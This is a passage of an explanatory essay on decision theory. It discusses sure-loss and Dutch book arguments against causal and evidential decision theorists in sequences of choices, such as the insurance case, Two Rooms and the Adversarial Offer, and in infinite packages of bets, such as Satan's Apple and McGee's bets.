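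If she starts out more than 55% confident that the opaque box holds $50, taking it alone has the higher causal value, and she will probably leave with $75. An evidential theorist takes the opaque box alone however confident she is at the start, because by her theory the first row is worth 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125, or $55.

Nobody would choose the third row if she could pick from all four at once. The evidential theorist would pick the first, and the causal theorist with even credences would pick the fourth, which she values at $35. The causal theorist loses $15 only because she makes her decisions one at a time.

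### A dilemma between two stages of one person

Spencer rejects causal decision theory but sees nothing irrational in this losing sequence. He treats the agent at each of the two stages as a separate player in a game. Each cell below gives the sequence's value according to causal decision theory, first at the first stage and then at the second.

| | Bets the predictor was right | Bets the predictor was wrong |
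|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | −$25, +$55 | +$25, +$25 |
| Takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | +$35, −$45 |

The figures differ because a causal theorist doesn't use the choice she is making as evidence about the box. In the first stage she considers the money and the bill equally likely. By the second stage her first choice is in the past, so she can use it as evidence, and she becomes 90% confident about what the box holds.

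To the first stage, taking both boxes looks $10 better whichever bet follows. To the second, betting that the predictor was right looks $30 better whichever boxes she took. Yet both stages would prefer a certain $25 to a certain loss of $15. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Many philosophers think that two people who can't make a binding agreement may rationally end up with the bad result. Spencer says the same about the two stages, since each does the best it can.

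The comparison is imperfect because each prisoner cares about his own sentence, while both stages of the agent want her to have as much money as possible. Both stages also consider the predictor 90% likely to be right. They conflict only because what she counts as evidence changes. She can foresee this change and still not know what else to do. If she takes the opaque box alone, hoping to secure the $25, she will then bet that the predictor was right, and she will owe $125 if the box holds the bill.

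### Two rooms

Spencer thinks that a different case does refute causal decision theory. It relies on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle, which he states for agents who care only about money and value it linearly:

*A rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a certain amount to a decision that forces a smaller amount.*

A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it, and forces an amount if she knows that every option would. The principle rests on the idea that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who will choose well among them. But a person with a brain lesion that makes her pick the worst option whenever she has several should prefer to have only one, so Spencer restricts the principle to perfectly rational agents.

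The case builds on the Frustrater, a problem Spencer devised with Ian Wells. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take a box, he put $100 in the other one. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever her credences about his prediction, the causal values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more to her. A causal theorist therefore never takes the envelope, and if the Frustrater is nearly infallible, she almost always gets nothing.

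In Two Rooms, the agent first chooses between Room 1, where she gets $35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. A causal theorist knows that in Room 2 she will take a box that is probably empty, so she enters Room 1, although she could have entered Room 2 and taken the envelope with $40. The Frustrater doesn't need to predict very accurately for this to happen. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that he put $100 in one box and nothing in the other, and that in those cases she has an 80% chance of picking the empty one, Room 2 is worth only $26 to her.

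She hasn't lost any money, but a small change to the example would make her lose some. Suppose somebody charges her $38 before she chooses a room. Room 1 then leaves her $3 down, while the envelope would have left her $2 up. If she can't avoid the charge, it gives her no reason to choose differently.

Spencer doesn't blame her for entering Room 1, since a certain $35 is a good deal given how she would choose in Room 2. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to choose that way in Room 2, and that a rational agent never has to protect herself from her own dispositions. Spencer adds that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't excuse her here. If she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, both stages value a box at $50, which is more than the $35 in Room 1, so a conflict between the stages can't explain why she stays out of Room 2.

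One reply is that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) uses Lara Buchak's theory, which values an option by starting from its worst result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose the function squares the chance, and the agent is 50% confident that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% confident of each box. A box is then worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50, or $31.25, so she prefers the envelope. Since she expects to take it, she also prefers Room 2.

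This works for some credences and attitudes to risk, but not for all. As she becomes sure that she will take the envelope, she also grows confident that each box holds $50. Solomon considers an agent who faces a 90% reliable predictor and adjusts her credences until they settle. She ends up indifferent between the three options and about 85% confident of taking the envelope. But her chance of getting at least $40 in Room 2 is then only about 87%, and squaring that chance makes the room worth about $30 to her, so she would still enter Room 1. A causal theorist who is more averse to risk could escape this problem, though it seems odd that avoiding a foreseeable $5 mistake should depend on how much she dislikes gambling.

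Others have changed the theory in different ways. Borchert (2023) looks for a solution in decision rules for imprecise credences. In *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022), Rothfus traces the problem to the fact that causal theorists value present and future acts differently. He describes a causal theory that values them in the same way and satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, but shows that valuing them in the same way isn't enough to satisfy the principle in every case.

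### Paying twenty cents to avoid an offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a sure loss that didn't depend on a perfect predictor. In their one-stage Adversarial Offer, the causal theorist loses $0.25 on average and regrets her purchase at once. The seller might therefore offer to reverse it for a small fee. But as with the tickets on the company's shares, foresight can protect her, because if she knew she would pay the fee, she wouldn't buy a box.

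They therefore put the extra choice first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal theorist who can't commit herself in advance knows that she will buy a box unless the sale is cancelled. On Monday she treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event, so she expects to lose $0.25 on it and pays the $0.20 to cancel. She is certain to lose $0.20, though she could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

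The sure-loss premise counts against her only if her options on Monday include refusing both offers. If her only options that day are to pay or not to pay, then not paying will lead her to buy a box on Tuesday, and she will lose $1 or gain $2. Someone who used evidential theory on Monday but knew that she would use causal theory on Tuesday would also pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the trouble comes from Tuesday's purchase, not from the theory she uses on Monday.

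They accept that some inconsistency over time is excusable. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied her, a causal theorist would pay to commit herself to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both. She can explain the change, because a commitment affects what the predictor puts in the box only if she makes it before the predictor studies her. Evidential theorists have a similar excuse in a version where both boxes are transparent. They would pay to commit themselves to one box before looking, but once they have seen the contents, their choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain, so they take both.

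In both of these cases, something happens between the two choices that justifies a change of view, but nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction. The buyer's view changes only because causal theory treats a present choice differently from a past or future one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that inconsistency over time leads to a Dutch book here, although people who defend such inconsistency often argue that it can't.

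Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses this case together with one from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, in which an agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. A predictor who is 80% reliable leaves nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box around the circle, and an invoice for $100 in the one after that. After she chooses, an assistant offers to switch her to the next box for $60 and tells her that the third is no longer available.

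Suppose she first chose A and has a credence of *a* that she will keep it. The causal value of keeping A is 70*a* − 70 dollars, and the value of switching to B is 70*a* − 60 dollars after the fee. Switching is $10 better whatever *a* is, so she pays. She also pays to switch if she starts with B or C, even if she knows about the offer from the beginning. The boxes are worth $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average. She could have had her final box without the fee by choosing it first.

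Causal theorists usually blame their poor results in Newcomb's problem on the predictor, who put less money in their boxes. Gallow admits that this excuse fails here, because an agent who refused to switch would do better with exactly the same boxes. He still accepts the loss, which he treats as a tragedy of the commons within one person. Fishermen can empty a lake through individually reasonable catches, and a person who can't bind her future self can ruin herself through individually reasonable choices.

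### What the agent can control

Ahmed uses the insurance case to attack the reasoning behind taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His version adds $50 to every figure in Spencer's table and leaves the transparent box empty. The guaranteed results are gains of $75 and $25, so nobody is certain to lose. As Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Causal theorists violate the principle for sequences, so he calls their principle for single acts "completely unmotivated".

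If Ahmed is right, this is a problem for others besides causal theorists. The sure-loss premise is also about choosing an act you know is worse than an alternative, so someone who excused the $15 loss would have no good reason to condemn buying both weather tickets for $1.10.

Schwarz replies that the single-act principle holds because you should make the most of your present situation. You control only what you do now, so you should treat your future acts like somebody else's. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma would do better if they both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone, and it would be strange to blame one of them for the pair's result. The buyer of the weather tickets has no such excuse, because she could decline both at once. This seems a good answer to Ahmed, since it explains why the premise holds for a package and can fail for a sequence.

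Schwarz acknowledges that this leaves a puzzle. In the insurance case the agent may learn nothing new between the two stages, and her desires stay the same, so one would expect her to reach the same result whether she chose twice or settled everything at once. Schwarz thinks this expectation is wrong, because only someone who settles both stages at once controls both.

More control isn't always better. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz lets the agent in Ahmed's version toss a coin to decide which boxes to take. The predictor always foresees her choice to toss it but can't foresee how it will land. If a causal theorist had to settle both stages at once, her only rational choice would be to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If she chooses at each stage separately, she can take the opaque box alone and then bet that the predictor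 was right, which gets her $125, so she would be foolish to pay to bind her later self.

That result depends on Schwarz's version of causal theory. On this version, when an agent could settle on more than one choice without wanting to change her mind, she should make the one she expects to turn out best. In Spencer's version of the insurance case, taking the opaque box alone is a choice she can settle on, because deciding on it makes her confident that the box holds $50. Schwarz's causal theorist therefore avoids the $15 loss, so the loss is a problem for only some causal theorists.

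Brian Hedden takes a similar view of control. Spencer cites him among the philosophers who deny that an agent's options can extend over several times, and Solomon cites him for the view that inconsistency over time is not a serious problem. On this view, "refuse both offers" is never an option for the buyer on Monday, because it describes two options that she has on different days. Spencer notes that causal theorists would benefit if Hedden were wrong. If "enter Room 2 and take box A" were a single option, at least one such option would have a causal value of $50 or more, and the causal theorist would choose Room 2. But Spencer agrees with Hedden that no such options exist.

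Edward McClennen defended the opposite view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued for resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out because she adopted it. A resolute buyer plans to refuse both offers. She declines to pay on Monday, and on Tuesday she doesn't buy a box that looks like a bargain, because she has already decided not to. Hedden's side will ask why yesterday's decision should outweigh what looks best today. She might answer that people who stick to their plans keep their twenty cents, though by Tuesday that money is safe whether or not she buys.

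Oesterheld and Conitzer examine a causal version of this idea, on which the agent should follow whatever policy she would have committed to at the start. Refusing both offers dominates paying the $0.20, so she never pays. But the prediction has already been made by Monday, so a policy of buying one of the boxes looks even better to her. She therefore avoids the sure loss but still loses money in expectation.

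The idea also makes her choices depend on irrelevant events. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she would have liked to commit to taking one box, because that would have affected the scan. Under the policy rule, she should therefore take one box on Saturday, but if her first decision had come after the scan, she should take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer are also unsure what the rule implies if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision for him, using their shared bank account. If the two have the same beliefs and use ordinary causal theory, she will pay the $0.20.

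Gallow points out that evidential and causal theorists can each accept or reject the duty to stick to a plan. Those who accept it avoid losses of this kind, unlike those who reject it. The dispute over sequences of choices is therefore largely separate from the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

People differ in how well they can stick to a plan, and that should affect how we judge them. If the buyer can trust on Monday that she will refuse the boxes on Tuesday, she can avoid the loss for free, and paying $0.20 is as foolish as buying both weather tickets. If she can't, paying may be her best choice on Monday. Any fault then lies in how she would choose on Tuesday, which is where Spencer finds it in Two Rooms. The insurance case is harder to criticise in this way, because the later choice there is a bet that a 90% reliable predictor was right, and almost nobody thinks that bet is a mistake.

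### Evidential theorists lose money too

Critics of causal theory usually recommend evidential theory, but it also has trouble with sequences of choices. Gallow imagines an evidential theorist who is choosing a box on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. If the predictor expected her to take box L, he put $100 in L and $110 in box M. If he expected her to take M, he left L empty and put $10 in M. He is 90% reliable, so by her theory L is worth $90 and M $20. Oliver can see inside the boxes and offers to tell her what they contain.

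She knows that if she listens, she will take M, because M holds $10 more whatever Oliver says. She considers that worse than taking L in ignorance. If the game's producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless she lets him speak, she gives up the money to keep him quiet, since $90 − $60 is more than $20. Whatever the predictor did, Oliver would have ended up $70 better off if she had listened and taken M. If the boxes contained $0 and $10, Oliver would lose $60 through her choices, when he would have gained $10 if she had listened.

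Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier awakening. Suppose that each time she wakes, she is 50% confident of heads and someone offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads. A causal theorist declines because the expected payoff of this one bet is −$0.25. An evidential theorist reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening, so she counts the $1 twice and gets an expected payoff of +$0.25. The philosopher R. A. Briggs had argued that evidential theorists with this credence were safe from Dutch books. Conitzer constructs a variant of the problem in which they accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and argues that the fault lies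 with evidential theory, not the credence.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence in which evidential theory does worse on average than one version of causal theory. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She then says "Up" or "Down", and a demon tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon is nearly perfect at predicting her strategy, meaning what she will say on heads and what she will say on tails. Her payoffs, in units of value, are these:

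| Coin and choice | The demon guesses heads | The demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads she should say "Up". On tails her best choice depends on what the demon expected her to say. If he expected "Up" on tails as well, he learns nothing useful from her choice and guesses at random, so "Up" is worth 34 and "Down" is worth 22. If he expected "Down" on tails, he will take "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so "Up" is worth 40 and "Down" is worth 44.

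An evidential theorist assumes that the demon predicted her correctly, so on tails she compares 34 for "Up" with 44 for "Down" and says "Down". The demon then always guesses right, and she averages 42. Weatherson compares her with someone who follows a causal theory of Gallow's. In this problem, that person adds up the two possible values of each choice and prefers "Up", because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. He always says "Up", so the demon has to guess at random, and he averages 127.

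Neither of them loses anything, so the game doesn't test the sure-loss premise. Weatherson uses it to show that evidential theorists can't defend their view by pointing out that they get richer in Newcomb's problem. He doesn't offer it as a refutation of their view. The average of 127 depends mainly on the prize of 400, which doesn't affect the choice on tails, where the two theories disagree. If that prize were 50, the follower of Gallow's theory would average 39.5 and the evidential theorist would still average 42.

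Ian Wells earlier described a two-step case in which an evidential theorist pays to limit her own later choices. Ahmed replied that comparing evidential and causal theorists' winnings in this case is unfair, because they expect to make different choices in the second step and so start with different evidence. Weatherson answers that they also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where Ahmed accepts comparing their winnings. Weatherson's own game avoids the objection, because when the coin lands tails, followers of both theories believe the same things about what they would have done on heads and still choose differently.

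Causal and evidential theorists have each accused the other of inconsistency over time. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), Rothfus examines the assumptions about the agent's beliefs that these charges rely on, and argues that under them every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent over time. A critic who uses a losing sequence against causal theory therefore can't assume that another theory satisfying both postulates would avoid the problem.

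*Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper listed on Rothfus's PhilPeople page, gives a related result about two principles. The first forbids an agent to assess her options by the value of events that her evidence rules out. The second requires her to do now whatever she knows she would do if she were better informed. Evidential theorists violate the second in Newcomb's problem, where they take one box but would take both if they could see inside. The paper shows that no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with causal and evidential theory whenever those two agree.

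## Packages of infinitely many bets

An agent who can make two or three choices together can compare the totals for each combination and choose the best. With infinitely many bets, there may be no best total, and taking all of them can guarantee a loss even though each bet, and every finite set of the bets, is acceptable.

Suppose a machine will pick one of the natural numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent thinks each is equally likely. She can't give every number the same positive credence, however small. At a millionth each, her credences in the first two million numbers would add up to 2. So she gives each number a credence of 0, although she is certain that the machine will pick one of them. A ticket that pays $1 if a particular number is picked is then worth nothing to her, and she will sell it for nothing. But if she sells a ticket on every number, exactly one of them will win, and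 she will have to pay $1 after collecting nothing.

No finite set of these tickets guarantees her a loss, because her credences obey the three basic laws of probability and the converse Dutch book theorem covers any finite number of bets. If she sells the first million tickets, for example, she will owe $1 only if the machine picks one of those numbers, and she is certain that it will pick a larger one. But her credences violate a stronger law called countable additivity, which extends the additivity law to infinite sequences of propositions. Her credences in the individual numbers add up to 0, but her credence that the machine will pick some number is 1. More generally, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, if her credences in the individual numbers add up to *c*, and *c* is less than 1, she loses $(1 − *c*) by selling every ticket at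 those prices, whichever number comes up.

She is only indifferent to selling a ticket for nothing, but a small change makes every bet attractive. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that God will pick one of infinitely many planets and that Satan offers the archangel Gabriel a bet on each. On the *n*th bet, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet *n*, and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ. Gabriel thinks each planet's chance of being picked is infinitesimal, so he wants every bet. But if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one of them and win less than $1 on the rest, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 and he misses one of these prizes. He therefore loses more than $1 overall.

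### Blaming the credences

One response is to say that rationality requires countable additivity. The agent would then have to favour some numbers, for example by giving each number *n* a credence of 1/2ⁿ. Countably additive credences always put more than 99% on some finite set of numbers and leave less than 1% for the infinitely many others. This is hard to accept if she has no reason to favour any number. *Beyond finite additivity* explains de Finetti's argument that if we may spread our credence evenly over finitely many possibilities, or over the points of an interval, we should be able to spread it evenly over the numbers too.

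Spreading credence evenly over the numbers also has strange consequences. Arntzenius and colleagues divide the numbers into the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the machine will pick an odd number. She knows in advance that her confidence will fall to a third whichever group she learns the number is in. With groups of five that each contain one odd number, it would fall to a fifth. She can therefore choose how confident to be by choosing which grouping to ask about. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this as a drawback of allowing such credences.

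The alternative is to keep the credences and deny that accepting each bet commits her to accepting them all. Hájek considers the package principle especially doubtful for infinite packages. The sure-loss premise doesn't show which response is right. It implies that she would be irrational to sell all the tickets knowingly, but her credences already give her reason not to, because she is certain that the whole package will cost her $1.

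The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the loss purely theoretical, since nobody can make and settle infinitely many bets. That seems hasty here, because the bettor could sign a single form that sells a ticket on every number, and she would have to pay out on only one. But someone who signs such a form is choosing the whole package at once and can see what it costs.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case without probabilities in which each step is good but taking all of them is disastrous. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She wants most of all to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

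Satan points out that Eve is better off taking piece 1 whatever she does about the rest. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and still doesn't have to leave. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

A version with money has the same structure. Suppose there is an envelope for every natural number, and envelope *n* contains $1/2ⁿ. An agent may take any finite number of envelopes for free, but must pay $10 if she takes infinitely many. Taking envelope *n* makes her $1/2ⁿ richer, whatever else she takes. Yet if she takes them all, she gets $1, pays $10 and ends up $9 poorer.

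Satan's reasoning would be fine if Eve had finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues compare it to choosing an outfit when your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear. If you have finitely many outfits, some outfit is at least as good as every other, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by changing into them. With infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, and then this proof doesn't work. Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece.

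If she has to decide about all the pieces at once, she should therefore compare complete selections. Taking none is better than taking all, and taking the first million is better than taking none. Arntzenius and colleagues think we can rank her options this way but can't say which one she should choose.

### Deciding piece by piece

Now suppose Eve decides about one piece after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. The commitment has to be extremely reliable, because if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her plan, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

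If she can't bind herself, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will influence the later ones. If taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is always sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that rationality requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million pieces won't help, because she will then have a good reason to take the next one.

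Arntzenius and colleagues make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should take piece 37 for her. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that this is causal reasoning. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, and an evidential theorist would count that in favour of refusing.

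On this view, Eve has to leave because she can't bind herself, and she has not been irrational. People who excuse the causal theorist's $15 loss in the insurance case will probably excuse Eve for the same reason. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the general claim behind this defence, that leading people to disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only when they can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that the claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

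In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Bartha, Barker and Hájek give examples in which a trader can exploit agents whose preferences have no obvious fault, much as one can exploit somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They consider several ways out, including binding, and conclude that if none of them works, being exploitable in this way doesn't show that someone's preferences are irrational.

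### McGee's bets

The agent who sells the lottery tickets has unusual credences, and one might blame those. In "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999), Vann McGee constructed an infinite package that is sure to lose money for an agent whose credences are perfectly ordinary and obey countable additivity. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers these bets:

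| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Never | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 | |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | −$1 | +$1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | | +$0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | | +$0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | | +$0.0625 |
| All the bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1.00 |

The list continues in the same way, so Bet 5 loses $46 if the first tails comes on toss 4. Every bet has a positive expected payoff, but each prize is $1 smaller than the loss on the next bet.

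Someone who stops after ten bets has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069. She loses $1 if tails comes earlier and almost certainly breaks even if it comes later, so her expected payoff is just under $2. With more bets, the prize gets bigger and less likely, and the expected payoff stays close to $2. If she takes all the bets, she keeps none of the prizes, because another bet always cancels each one.

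The construction works only if the agent's utility is unbounded, so that there is no limit to how much good a prize could do her. Someone who values every dollar equally, however many she has, meets this condition. If the value of money levelled off for her, she would eventually refuse a bet, because the next prize would no longer make up for a loss that is twice as likely.

This is awkward for defenders of Dutch book arguments who assume linear value, as Christensen does for his simple agents. The assumption helps his argument avoid one objection, but it also makes these agents vulnerable to McGee's package, however good their credences are.

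McGee concluded that an agent in this position has "no rational plan of action". Arntzenius and colleagues are less pessimistic. They say that if she has to answer all the offers at once, she should compare complete sets of bets, as Eve compares sets of apple pieces. Accepting the first ten bets is better than accepting none, which is better than accepting all. Some sets have no expected payoff. For example, the sum for the odd-numbered bets starts $1.50 − $2.50 + $2.625 − $2.875 and never converges.

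Infinite sums can behave oddly even when nothing depends on chance. In another of their examples, infinitely many friends, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, stand in a line, and each friend *n* gives $*n* to friend *n* − 1. Everyone ends up $1 richer, although no money came in from outside.

### Which infinite packages should count?

If people with ideal credences can face a sure loss from infinitely many bets, facing one doesn't show that someone's credences are bad. So anyone who uses the lottery tickets to defend countable additivity needs a reason to count the sure loss from that package, but not from McGee's, against a person's credences.

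*Coherence of countably many bets* (Stern and Kadane 2013) studies a rule that distinguishes the lottery tickets from McGee's bets. The rule allows an infinite package only if the absolute values of its ticket prices have a finite sum and its net payoff is well defined in every state. The total price then doesn't depend on the order of the bets. Under this rule, an agent who has prices for a suitably complete set of propositions avoids sure losses exactly when her prices obey countable additivity. The lottery tickets are free, so the rule allows them. It excludes McGee's package because a ticket that pays the prize in one of the later bets is worth nearly $3, and infinitely many prices of that size have no finite sum.

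Lopez-Wild defends a similar restriction in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. A package counts only if the expected payoffs of larger and larger finite parts of it approach the expected payoff of the whole. McGee's package fails this test because the expected payoffs of its finite parts approach $2, while that of the whole is −$1. Lopez-Wild argues that, under this restriction, agents who obey countable additivity are exposed only to unavoidable sure losses, while those who violate it are exposed to avoidable ones.

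However, "unavoidable" here means that even people with ideal credences are exposed to the loss. Anyone offered McGee's bets can still avoid losing money by declining some of them. The test also seems to exclude the lottery tickets. The seller's credences give every finite set of tickets an expected payoff of $0, but they give the full set an expected payoff of −$1.

A theorem by the statistician David Freedman, which Lopez-Wild discusses, instead requires the running total of the bets to stay within a fixed limit in every state. The lottery tickets meet this requirement because the seller never owes more than $1, but McGee's bets don't. Lopez-Wild supports such a limit by pointing out that real gamblers have limited cash. But real gamblers don't make infinitely many bets either, so this is a weak reason to accept one package and exclude the other.

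### Losses that can be as small as you like

The lottery tickets lose the same $1 in every state. Suppose the agent who gives each number a credence of 0 can instead sign a contract that costs her $1/*n* if the machine picks the number *n*. She would lose money whichever number came up, and she could decline for free.

Yet her expected loss from signing is zero. She is certain that the machine will pick a number above 1,000, so her expected loss can't be more than a tenth of a cent. She is just as certain that the number will be above a million, or above any other particular number, so her expected loss is smaller than every positive amount. The earlier proof that expected utility rules out sure losses relied on there being a smallest possible loss, and this contract has none. If she instead gave each number *n* a credence of 1/2ⁿ, her expected loss would be about $0.69.

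De Finetti wanted to permit credences of 0 in every number, so he couldn't treat every certain loss as a sign of incoherence. As Schervish and colleagues explain, he ruled out an option only if another was better by at least some fixed amount in every state. Declining the contract is better in every state, but by amounts that get as close to zero as you like.

The sure-loss premise has no such condition, so it forbids the contract. That seems right for someone who wants only money, since she knows she will have more of it if she declines. She can follow the premise without changing her credences, because accepting and declining have the same expected value and she can use dominance to break the tie. Dominance never conflicts with expected value, since an option that is better in every state can't have a lower expected payoff. De Finetti needed the fixed amount because he measured an agent's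 credences by the prices she considers fair, and by her credences $0 is a fair price for the contract.

### Is the loss still avoidable?

A loss is avoidable if at least one alternative is certain to leave the agent with more, so "avoidable" has a clear meaning even when no option is best. Taking all the envelopes is an avoidable loss of $9, because she could leave them all and lose nothing. It doesn't matter that taking a few would be better still. As with shorter sequences, it is less clear whether she has the option of stopping if she takes the envelopes one at a time and can't commit to a plan in advance.

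The broader principle that a rational agent never chooses a dominated option does fail. Every finite selection of envelopes is worse than a larger one, so whatever she chooses is dominated. It would be harsh to call her irrational for taking the first million.

The same difficulty can arise for the sure-loss premise. Suppose each of her options also includes a $1 fee. If she takes the first *k* envelopes, she loses $1/2ᵏ overall, and she would have lost less by taking one more. Every option is then an avoidable sure loss, so the premise implies that she is irrational whatever she does. This can't happen with finitely many options, because at least one of them is not dominated.

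A margin like de Finetti's solves the problem. Suppose the revised premise rules out a sure loss only if some alternative is better by at least one cent in every state. Taking the first seven envelopes is then acceptable, since it loses less than a cent, but taking all of them still isn't. The revised premise can never rule out every option. If it did, she could keep switching to something at least a cent better in every state until she was no longer making a loss.

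The size of the margin is arbitrary, and the revised premise no longer forbids the contract that costs $1/*n*. So it is best to use the margin only when there are infinitely many options. If all the amounts are in whole cents, the margin makes no difference, because an option that is better in every state is better by at least a cent.
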